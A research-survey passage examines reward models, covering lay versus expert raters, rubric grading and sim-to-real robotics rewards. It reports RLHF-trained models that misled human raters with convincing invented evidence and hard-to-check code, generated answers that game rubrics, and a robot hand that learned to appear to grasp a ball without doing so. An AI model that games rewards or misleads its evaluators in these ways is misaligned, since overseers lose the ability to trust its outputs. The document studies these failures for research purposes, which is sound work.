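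## From ordinary raters to expert work

Anyone can see that one answer is longer than another, but most people can't see that a diagnosis is wrong or that a contract leaves out a necessary clause. If raters choose whichever answer looks right to them, the reward model learns to score answers by how right they look to those raters.

### When raters cannot check the work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) had people judge the outputs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which were which. One task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. The other task used programming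 problems from APPS. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

For QuALITY, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task, and the other on general data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how their raters checked programs.

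| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

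The trained models' mistakes were harder to notice. On QuALITY, the untrained model sometimes switched which answer it was defending partway through, while the trained one argued consistently and supported its wrong answers with convincing invented evidence. On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

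The QuALITY results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that during training the model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage and the reward model saw none of it. In 86–88% of examples, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore reward plausible arguments but had almost no way to reward correct answers.

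Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human ratings, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming runs. However, they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They report that the original researchers defended the missing text as realistic, because human raters often have limited information too.

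That defence is reasonable for an extreme case where the source of the reward can't check anything. The experiment then shows that such a reward can teach a model to persuade, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when raters can check part of the work. It also doesn't compare laypeople with experts, since the raters were competent readers and programmers who were short of time.

### Where lay and expert judgments differ

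Experts and laypeople can disagree even when both have plenty of time. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed pairs of literary excerpts of up to 450 words to 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. One excerpt in each pair was by a trained writer and the other by a language model, both imitating the same famous author.

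The reported odds ratios imply that the trained readers preferred the AI's writing on quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. A Bradley–Terry model would score the AI excerpts about 1.0 lower than the human ones on average if fitted to the trained readers' choices, and about 0.3 higher if fitted to the general readers' choices.

The trained readers also agreed with one another more. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the trained readers had also written the human excerpts. Although none of them judged their own work, their shared education may have led them to prefer one another's writing.

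The disagreement depended on which model wrote the excerpts. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's writing, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Before fine-tuning, trained readers had marked down excerpts that an AI detector could recognize, partly because of their clichés, while general readers had not. Whether lay labels are a fair substitute for expert ones may therefore depend on which model wrote the text.

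*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains conflicting verdicts on AI stories by estimating how much weight each reader gives to features of the text. One group, made up largely of lay readers, cared most about qualities such as readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. A reward model trained on these readers' choices could predict them perfectly and still have the wrong weights for predicting an editor's choices.

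In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers and experts rated supportive replies to people with personal problems. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Rating every reply higher by the same amount would not harm a reward model trained on comparisons, because it would not change which reply is preferred. The low agreement between crowd workers and experts (a median weighted kappa of 0.33) is more serious because it can change that preference.

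Language models used as judges also often disagree with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found that model judges agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with clinical psychologists 64%. Each field had only 25 prompts and ten experts, so both figures are uncertain.

### How experts label, and what it costs

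Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects, through a labelling company and at $250 an hour, to get reliable labels for the questions in *Multimodal RewardBench*, which combine text and images. At that rate, a comparison that takes three experts ten minutes each costs $125, and 10,000 comparisons cost $1.25 million. By contrast, Wen and colleagues paid their QuALITY raters $1.50 to $3 per judgment.

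For each knowledge or mathematics question, Yasunaga and colleagues had one model write ten answers, then paired one that reached the correct final answer with one that didn't. The specialists checked the reasoning behind the correct answer and found flaws in 40% of cases, which the researchers discarded. For open-ended tasks, three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs with no majority for either response, which probably removed many of the closest comparisons.

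It is cheaper to have experts check a model's labels. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chinese law. Legal annotators wrote grading criteria for each question, a language model or a fixed rule scored the answers, and an annotator then checked each proposed pair. The benchmark contains only the 1,331 pairs where the annotator agreed with the automatic preference. In a blind recheck of a small sample, human annotators agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

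Another way to save money is to mix experts with cheaper raters and estimate how reliable each one is. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β · p + (1 − β) / K

Here p is the probability the model gives to that label, K is the number of possible labels, and β is the rater's reliability, which training estimates along with the model's weights. With two possible labels and p = 0.8, a rater with β = 0.9 should give that label 77% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.1 should give it 53% of the time. Labels from the less reliable rater therefore have little influence on the model.

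On three text-classification datasets with raters of mixed ability, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test it on reward models, and it may not work well for them. The formula assumes that unreliable raters guess at random, although the method also helped in simulations where their mistakes followed a pattern. If most lay raters share a mistaken preference, the method could still misclassify the few experts as unreliable.

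### Testing general reward models on expert labels

There is little direct evidence on whether reward models trained on lay judgments can predict expert judgments. The most informative experiment would collect lay and expert labels for the same pairs of outputs, train a reward model on each set, and test both on new expert comparisons, some from another profession. The available studies instead test finished reward models, whose training data differ in many ways besides the raters' expertise.

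*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. The researchers asked scientists to rate research ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers, and 6,749 replied. The researchers turned the ratings into pairs and compared them with the scores of three leading general reward models. The best of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, agreed with the scientists on 49% of pairs for novelty, 53% for feasibility and 55% for the probability of being true.

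A reward model trained on the scientists' own ratings did better, scoring 62–69% in biology and 62–67% in social science. Bao and colleagues found that conference peer reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. Their task was different, but the result suggests that much of the model's remaining error comes from disagreement among experts.

General reward models may still be able to recognize a good idea despite this result. They give each idea a single score, and there is no particular reason to expect that score to track novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own work, so a model trained on their ratings may have partly learned that preference.

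The same Skywork model did much better on law, choosing the right answer in 78.1% of Huang and colleagues' pairs. Legal questions usually have a definite answer, and the researchers selected pairs with a clear difference in quality. Whether a task has a definite answer may therefore matter more than whether it belongs to a profession. The table compares several ways of using one base model, Qwen3-8B, to judge legal answers.

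| Use of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompted, no extra training | 75.7 |
| Prompted, with the reference answer | 82.3 |
| Scalar reward model, general preferences (Skywork) | 78.1 |
| Scalar reward model, 39,000 legal pairs | 73.0 |
| Generative reward model, 39,000 legal pairs | 79.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law. Their main evidence is that large general language models beat most of the specialized reward models. Claude Opus 4.7, with prompting alone, was right 86.9% of the time. But the table doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because reward models trained on general preferences did better than the same kind of model trained on legal pairs.

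The legal pairs may have been poor training data. GPT-5.2 labelled them, and most came from exam questions. Each pair also compared the best of six answers with the worst, so the difference in quality was usually large. The benchmark includes closer comparisons, so this is another case of training on easy pairs and testing on harder ones.

Feedback from ordinary users can nevertheless teach a reward model something about correctness. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one on 186,000 chatbot responses, using each user's next message to estimate their satisfaction. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore misleading style, their 8-billion-parameter model was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models.

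Users may know things that hired raters don't, such as whether the code ran. They would have less of an advantage in judging a contract whose flaw causes trouble only years later. Peng and colleagues did not test their model on professional work labelled by experts.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer to a particular task, each worth a number of points. Criteria for required content have positive points, and criteria for errors have negative ones. A judge, usually a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and a common way to calculate the score is

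score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a patient's family asks whether an 82-year-old who often falls should take blood thinners. The rubric gives 8 points for calculating the stroke risk correctly and 6 for explaining that the dose also depends on weight and kidney function. It subtracts 6 for recommending a reduced dose without that information. An answer that calculates the risk correctly but recommends a reduced dose without mentioning weight or kidney function scores (8 − 6) / 14, or 0.14.

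Rubrics let an expert decide once what matters in an answer to a task, and a cheaper judge can then grade any number of answers. If the expert lists kidney function in the rubric, the judge only has to check whether an answer mentions it. The expert still has to write a new rubric for each task, so developers would like language models to write the rubrics.

Huang and colleagues asked five language models to write a short rubric before judging each legal pair. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for four of them but fell from 80.7% to 71.8% for Kimi K2.5. The researchers suggest that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, where a lawyer would have named the specific legal issue.

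Generators can also exploit model-written rubrics. A criterion such as "mentions kidney function" rewards an answer that uses the phrase even if it gives no useful advice. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) classed nearly 99% of the tasks and rubrics their models generated as open to this kind of gaming. Their method, RRI, is meant to repair the rubrics before training.

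### From medicine to finance, law and science

A reward model can carry at least a crude preference from one profession to another. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs to prefer harmful advice. The one trained on medical pairs preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial pairs, and the one trained on financial pairs preferred it in 97% of medical pairs. This result may not extend to finer judgments, because telling harmful advice from sound advice is much easier than choosing between two competent legal opinions.

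RRI tests transfer between professions on harder work, but only the generator moves to the new profession. A language model writes medical tasks and rubrics using reference texts. Another model, the adversary, then writes an answer that tries to satisfy the rubric while being as useless as possible, and an honest answer is written without access to the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the method adds criteria that only the honest answer meets, or penalties that only the useless one incurs, and rewrites the task. It does this at most twice. The generator then trains on the tasks with GRPO, while the exploits found so far guide the writing of new tasks and rubrics.

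Dai and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model in this way and tested it on two benchmarks with rubrics written by experts. PRBench Hard has 550 tasks in finance and law. ProfBench has 40 report-writing tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting.

| Training | PRBench Hard | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.345 |
| Generated medical tasks, rubrics not repaired | 0.201 | 0.392 |
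| RRI on medical tasks | 0.255 | 0.425 |

Training on generated tasks alone raised scores by 1.2 points (0.012) on PRBench Hard, which covers finance and law, and by 4.7 points on ProfBench. Improving the rewards added another 5.3 and 3.3 points, which is most of the total gain on PRBench Hard but less than half on ProfBench. ProfBench has only ten tasks per field, so its results for single fields are very uncertain.

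Even these figures may overstate what the repairs contributed, because RRI also keeps revising the instructions for creating tasks and rubrics. In a medical test with a 9-billion-parameter model, these revisions raised the score from 0.424 to 0.506 without the adversary, and adding the adversary raised it only to 0.533. The comparison on finance, law and science doesn't separate the two effects.

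No person labelled any of the training data, so the experiment can't show whether lay preferences predict expert ones. It also doesn't show that a medical reward model can grade legal work, because grading in the new fields used the experts' rubrics. The generator may have learned habits that are useful in any profession, such as giving specific facts and stating what information is missing.

The rubrics' faults also differed between fields. Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 exploits from runs on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In medicine, the most common fault was ambiguous wording (35%). In the finance and law runs, it was failing to penalize wrong or harmful content (39%). In the runs based on ProfBench, it was a rubric whose answer was wrong, outdated or too narrow (32%). An adversary can expose loose wording without knowing much about the field, but correcting a wrong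 answer in the rubric requires a person or source with the right one.

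## From simulated robots to real ones

In robotics, the comparisons may come from a simulator, even though what matters is how a physical robot behaves. The thing being judged therefore changes too, which doesn't happen when a lay rater and an expert judge the same contract.

Sim-to-real transfer can mean two things here. In policy transfer, a reward model helps train a policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements, entirely in simulation. The developer then runs the finished policy on a real robot without the reward model. In reward transfer, the reward model scores what a physical robot did. Only reward transfer tests how well the reward model scores real behaviour. In policy transfer, the policy can work well on a real robot even if the reward model would give absurd scores to real clips, because the reward model is never used to score them.

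### Policies that leave the reward model behind

Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight robotics tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using 700 human comparisons per task. As a baseline, they also trained policies on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons labelled automatically from each task's true reward. Across these tasks and the Atari games, policies trained on human feedback learned most of what policies can learn from the true reward. The researchers also used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no ready-made reward existed. None of these experiments involved a physical robot.

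Throughout training, people compared clips of the policy's latest behaviour, which kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That safeguard ends when the policy moves to a physical robot, unless people keep comparing clips there.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, ran policies trained this way on a physical robot arm. To reduce the number of comparisons needed for a new task, they first trained the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks. They used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on a handful of new comparisons produce a good reward model. In simulation, their approach generally matched PEBBLE, an established method, with a twentieth of the comparisons.

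In the physical test, a Franka Panda arm had to reach a point or push a block to a position specified only by the learned reward. Averaged over two goals each, it missed by about 6 cm when reaching and 12 cm when pushing, compared with 12 cm and 23 cm for PEBBLE. The pushing results varied a lot, and for one goal the miss was 19 ± 17.5 cm. Hejna and Sadigh write that whether reward models can adapt under larger shifts, including sim-to-real transfer, "remains in question". The robot test doesn't answer this, because the policies learned in the simulator.

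Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep a hand-written reward and train a network only to correct it:

reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior reward can be a rough guess, such as minus the distance between the hand and the block. The correction, which stays between −1 and 1, is fitted to comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. Cao and colleagues trained policies in the PyBullet simulator, with labels computed from the true reward, then transferred the policies to a real Franka arm without further training. The table compares the method with PEBBLE, which has no prior reward.

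| Task on the physical arm | Training steps in simulation | PEBBLE, success (%) | With prior reward, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 150,000 | 95 | 100 |
| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50 | 70 |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90 | 95 |
| Pick up a cube and move it | 600,000 | 0 | 85 |
| Pick up a cube and move it | 800,000 | 0 | 95 |

The paper reports 100 real attempts for each figure, but some of its other percentages, such as 33.3%, are impossible with 100 attempts. All of the percentages are possible with 60 attempts, which would make the difference between 90% and 95% only three attempts.

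PEBBLE had already learned more slowly in the simulator, so its failure to pick up the cube is not a failure of transfer. The set-up also made transfer fairly easy. Cameras located the cube by a marker on it, so the policy received the same kind of numbers on the real table as in the simulator and did not have to interpret images.

Human labels would have made the task harder because they take time and can be wrong. At 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, a policy trained for 800,000 steps uses 8,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison, so 8,000 would take 7 to 11 hours. On a simulated button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues' method succeeded 98.8% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 46.0% when 15% were wrong.

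### A reward model for real video

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that scores videos of physical robots. Robometer builds on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, which accepts both text and images. Given a video and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the table", Robometer estimates how much of the task the robot has completed at each frame, from 0 to 1. These estimates serve as the reward.

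Labeling progress in successful demonstrations takes almost no manual work. If a clip has T frames, frame t gets the target t/T, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. This doesn't work for failed attempts. A robot may carry a marker to the pen holder and then drop it, losing the progress it had made, and scoring every frame by hand would take a lot of work. General-purpose reward models for robots had therefore made little use of failed attempts.

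It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better than a failed one at the same task. Robometer's training uses such comparisons alongside the progress labels:

loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

For the preference loss, the model gets an instruction and two videos and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. For the success loss, it predicts at each frame whether the task is finished. A failed attempt without a progress score contributes only to the preference loss. The preference output is not the reward, but it shares most of its network with the progress output, so learning to recognize failure can improve the progress scores too.

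In some collections, the operator stopped the camera at very different times after the robot had finished, which makes t/T a poor measure of progress. Liang and colleagues still used these collections, but only for comparisons. They include more than 100,000 recordings from one type of two-armed robot.

They did not need new human labels, because the way they built each pair determined the better video. They used three kinds of pair:

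- two attempts at the same task, one of which went better;
- a video of the requested task and a video of a different one;
- a successful video and a version of it that runs partly or wholly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

These comparisons are about as easy as they can be, but in use the model has to score the clumsy, partly successful attempts of a robot that is still learning.

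Every clip in a comparison has eight frames, spread evenly between a random start and end point. If clips varied in length, and failed attempts usually ran longer because the robot kept trying until time was up, the model could learn to prefer the shorter clip regardless of its content, much as reward models for text learn to prefer longer answers. Using eight frames for both clips removes this cue, though some trace of duration may remain because frames from a longer attempt are further apart in time.

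### Robometer in unseen scenes

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings from three universities, made in scenes that don't appear in the training data. The paper's main text gives the total as 976 recordings, but its breakdown by robot adds up to 571. One measure is the correlation between score and time within successful videos. A model that raised its score with every frame would get a perfect 1, so this measure can't show whether Robometer detects failure.

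Kendall's τ is more informative. For pairs of attempts at the same task that differ in quality, τ is the number the model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by the number of pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means that the model ranks 82% of the pairs correctly. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers added to the training.

| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Final score of successes minus failures |
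|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

With progress labels alone, the model did well on the first measure but scored failures almost as high as successes. Adding comparisons improved the ranking a great deal, even when the pairs came only from mismatched instructions and reversed videos, without failed attempts. Reversed videos, which are among the easiest pairs to make, seem to matter most. Leaving them out of the full method lowered τ from 0.64 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without the mismatched instructions and 0.59 without the pairs of better and worse attempts.

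The choice of loss also mattered. With the usual Bradley–Terry loss, where the model scores each video separately, Liang and colleagues got a τ of only 0.33. They suggest that a model is more accurate when it processes both videos together.

Robometer's preference output was right for 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks, but only 82.5% of pairs showing better and worse attempts at the same task. Its progress scores also ranked attempts less well on RoboFAC, a separate collection of real and simulated robot failures, where τ was 0.44. Further training on RoboFAC raised τ to 0.80, so the million recordings used in the earlier training had not covered every kind of failure.

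### Making failures out of successes

In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained their reward models only on video of real robots. RoboReward scores a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the available recordings show successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures from them in two ways.

Some examples of partial success and failure came from pairing a successful video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a success for the original instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Other examples came from cutting a successful video short. A vision-language model filtered out doubtful labels, and people checked all 2,831 test examples.

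The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini, a general model without this training, was off by 0.69. RoboReward's accuracy was also uneven, with an average error of 1.39 points on one two-armed robot. The next table shows what the manufactured failures contributed to the 4-billion-parameter version. RoboArena is the part of the test that contains natural failures, recorded while people evaluated robot policies.

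| Training data | Average error, whole test | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (original vision-language model) | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training without manufactured failures made the model worse overall than no training at all. Every demonstration had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give videos from these collections a 5 whatever the instruction. Adding manufactured failures corrected this. But outside RoboArena, the test failures were made by the same two procedures as the training failures, and on RoboArena's natural failures, training on manufactured ones made no difference. Robometer's results with reversed videos are better evidence that artificial failures help with real ones,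 because they come from tests on failures that robots actually produced.

On Liang and colleagues' ranking test, Robometer had a τ of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.47 for the larger one. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's 45,000 examples instead of their own million recordings, it scored 0.55. More of its lead over the smaller RoboReward model therefore came from the data than from the method.

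The two tests rank the RoboReward models differently. On Lee and colleagues' test, the larger model has a smaller error (0.67 compared with 0.85), and the version of Robometer trained on their data falls between the two at 0.75. A model can give nearly correct scores and still rank an attempt that deserves a 3 above one that deserves a 4. A developer who wants to train a robot with a reward model needs to know which test better predicts the outcome, and the surest way to find out is to train a robot.

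### Training physical robots with learned rewards

Reinforcement learning tests a reward model harder than any fixed set of videos, because the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward to train a WidowX arm on two tasks not in its training data. They changed only the source of the reward, keeping the algorithm and starting policy the same. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

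| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel (%) | Open a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5 | 10 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

The run with a human judge shows how much the robot could learn when the rewards were right, so the gap between that run and the RoboReward run estimates how much the reward model's mistakes reduced learning. The gap was five trials out of 20 with the monkey and two with the drawer, though a difference of two trials could easily be chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model trained for robotics, was wrong by 0.91 points on average in the video test, and the robot learned much less from its rewards.

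Liang and colleagues had a Franka arm take a bowl out of a dish rack that got in the way of its gripper. About 45 minutes of training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's rewards raised it to 55%. On a longer task, putting a toy corn cob into a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's left it at 20%. Each success rate again comes from 20 trials, and the comparison used the smaller RoboReward model.

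The reward models also determined when an attempt counted as a success and ended. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake.

These experiments are the best evidence that a learned reward can evaluate real behaviour well enough to improve it. But both reward models depend on what the camera shows. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or the stability of a grip, so it may not detect a failure until the object falls. Gao and colleagues mention a case where human raters had the same limitation, so a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

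### How much the simulated data contributed

Neither Robometer's experiments nor RoboReward's isolate the effect of simulated data. About 10% of Robometer's million recordings come from simulators, but the share is about 73% (102,000 of 140,000) in the collections that contain both successful and failed attempts. Much of the data on failure available to Robometer is therefore simulated, yet it ranks real failures fairly well.

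That would be encouraging if the simulated recordings were responsible, but Liang and colleagues removed simulated and real failed attempts together when they measured the effect of failures. A collection's share of the recordings is also only a rough guide to its influence, because the training procedure first selects which kind of pair to make and then draws from the collections that can supply it.

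In one experiment, run entirely in simulation, the researchers trained Robometer on some of the household tasks in the LIBERO benchmark and tested it on others. Adding failed attempts to the training data raised τ from 0.74 to 0.92, a larger gain than in real unseen scenes, where τ rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The researchers made the LIBERO failures by adding random noise to successful movements. Training on these failures helps a model recognize similar ones in the test, but a real robot can also fail by moving smoothly towards the wrong cup.

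RoboReward shows that a useful reward model doesn't need simulated video. Lee and colleagues used a simulator only to choose the type of score the reward model would give. On three simulated tasks, policies learned faster from a reward model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. Reward models with smaller errors also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

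The closest thing to a test of simulated data is a comparison of Robometer trained on RoboReward's real recordings (0.55) with Robometer trained on its own mixed collection (0.64). But the mixed collection is more than 20 times larger and includes more kinds of robot, so the difference can't be attributed to simulation. A clean test would be to train three copies of the same model on equal numbers of failures, one on simulated failures, one on real failures and one on a mixture, then compare them on new real failures.

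### The same reward under different physics

A reward that fits everything in the simulator can still lead to the wrong behavior in a real robot. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) which rewards fit different kinds of data equally well, even when the amount of data is unlimited.

Suppose a robot can give a box a fast push. In the simulator, the box stops on the target (outcome A) half the time and slides past it (outcome B) half the time. One possible reward gives 1 point for either outcome, and another gives 2 points for A and 0 for B. Their averages in the simulator are equal:

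0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The real floor has more friction, so A occurs 90% of the time. The averages are now different:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Suppose a slow push is worth 1.5 points both in the simulator and on the real floor. In the simulator, it is better than the fast push under both rewards. On the real floor, it is still better under the first reward, but the fast push is better under the second. If the developer can't tell from the data which reward is right, they don't know which push the real robot should learn.

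Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ is the state that follows an action. It moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. They proved that wherever the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones, a reward can match the true averages in the simulator and have any averages at all in reality. For instance, giving 124.75 points for A and −122.75 for B makes the fast push worth an average of 100 points on the real floor, while its average in the simulator is still 1.

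Such extreme rewards are easy to rule out by setting bounds. If every reward must lie between 0 and 2, an average of 1 in the simulator can correspond to an average anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 on the real floor. If A's real probability is 55%, that range shrinks to 0.9–1.1. Bounded rewards and an accurate simulator therefore limit the damage, although the theorem assumes neither.

This ambiguity didn't affect the physical tests by Hejna and Sadigh or Cao and colleagues in the same way, because their policies had finished learning before the tests began. The danger arises when a developer uses the learned reward to train again on the physical robot or in a second simulator with different physics.

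### Which data leave the ambiguity

The developer can rule out the wrong reward if the data show the value of each outcome, but not if they show only an action's average result.

| Data from the simulator | Can they distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 0)? |
|---|---|
| The expected total reward of each action | No |
| Demonstrations by an expert | No |
| Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise that show both outcomes | Yes, including the size of the difference |
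| Comparisons without noise that show both outcomes | Yes, but not the size of the difference |

Demonstrations fail because an expert chooses actions by their average results. In the simulator, an expert who wants the box on the target and one who doesn't care where it stops would both choose the slow push. Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity about the expert's goal remains for a perfect expert and for two standard models of an imperfect one, so more demonstrations in the same simulator don't help.

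With enough labels, a developer can use comparisons to tell which reward is right, because the rater sees what happened. Under the (1, 1) reward, a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses a clip of A over a clip of B half the time. Under the (2, 0) reward, the rater chooses A 88% of the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the simulator.

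The proof assumes that raters' mistakes follow the formula exactly and that raters compare clips of every length, including single steps and empty clips. If all the clips have the same length, adding the same amount to every step's reward changes none of the comparisons. The added amount can matter when an attempt can end early, because the robot gains more by continuing when the reward per step is higher.

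Raters who never make mistakes provide less information. Their choices show that A is better than B, which rules out (1, 1), but they don't show how much better. Suppose they also rank the slow push between A and B. That order fits 2 points for A, 1.5 for the slow push and 0 for B, but it also fits 1.6, 1.5 and 0. On the real floor, the fast push is worth 1.8 points in the first case and 1.44 in the second, so the fast push is the better choice in the first case and the slow push in the second. Comparing longer clips can narrow the possibilities, but not always enough to determine which push is better.

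Robometer's pairs resemble these noise-free comparisons because a successful attempt always ranks above a failed one. The pairs alone would rank attempts without measuring how far apart they are, so the progress labels have to supply that information.

Comparisons help only if the labels depend on the actual outcome. If a rater judges the fast push before the box stops, or if a program labels clips by each action's expected reward, the labels again depend only on averages and the ambiguity returns. Comparisons also can't cover outcomes that the simulator never produces. If real boxes sometimes tip over and simulated ones never do, no clip shows a tipped box, so the learned reward for tipping could be anything.

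### Choosing environments so that rewards transfer

Demonstrations are more informative when they come from more than one environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) studied when a reward inferred this way still works after the physics changes.

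In their setting, the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the outcome. This rules out S′-redistribution, but a related problem remains. If an expert always pushes fast on one floor, this could mean that the expert wants the box on the target or just likes pushing fast. On a floor where fast pushes overshoot, only an expert who cares about the target would push differently, so demonstrations on both floors can separate the two rewards.

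Earlier work had found an exact condition under which two environments are enough if the developer knows both experts' policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that this condition isn't sufficient when the developer has only a limited number of demonstrations. Their counterexample has two states, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, a single action in state 0 makes the expert slightly more likely to stay there.

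The condition holds, but the experts have almost no way to show what they want. A reward for being in the wrong state explains their behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. A policy trained on that incorrect reward does badly in a third environment, where actions do control the next state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much two environments differ. They prove that a reward transfers to any physics if it makes both experts' behaviour close enough to optimal and the two environments are different enough. With a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the physics. They test these results in a simple grid world.

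A developer therefore gains little by collecting demonstrations at two nearly equal friction settings in a simulator. The settings should differ enough that an expert with the intended goal would act differently from one with another goal that fits the existing data. This requires collecting demonstrations in both environments from experts who share the same goal. If the developer has only one environment, it should be as close to the real one as possible.

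Letting the reward depend only on the state, such as the position of the box, can also help, because the robot then can't earn reward for pushing fast. Adding other kinds of data from the same simulator may help less. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows, but found that most sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. They too suggest collecting data in several environments.

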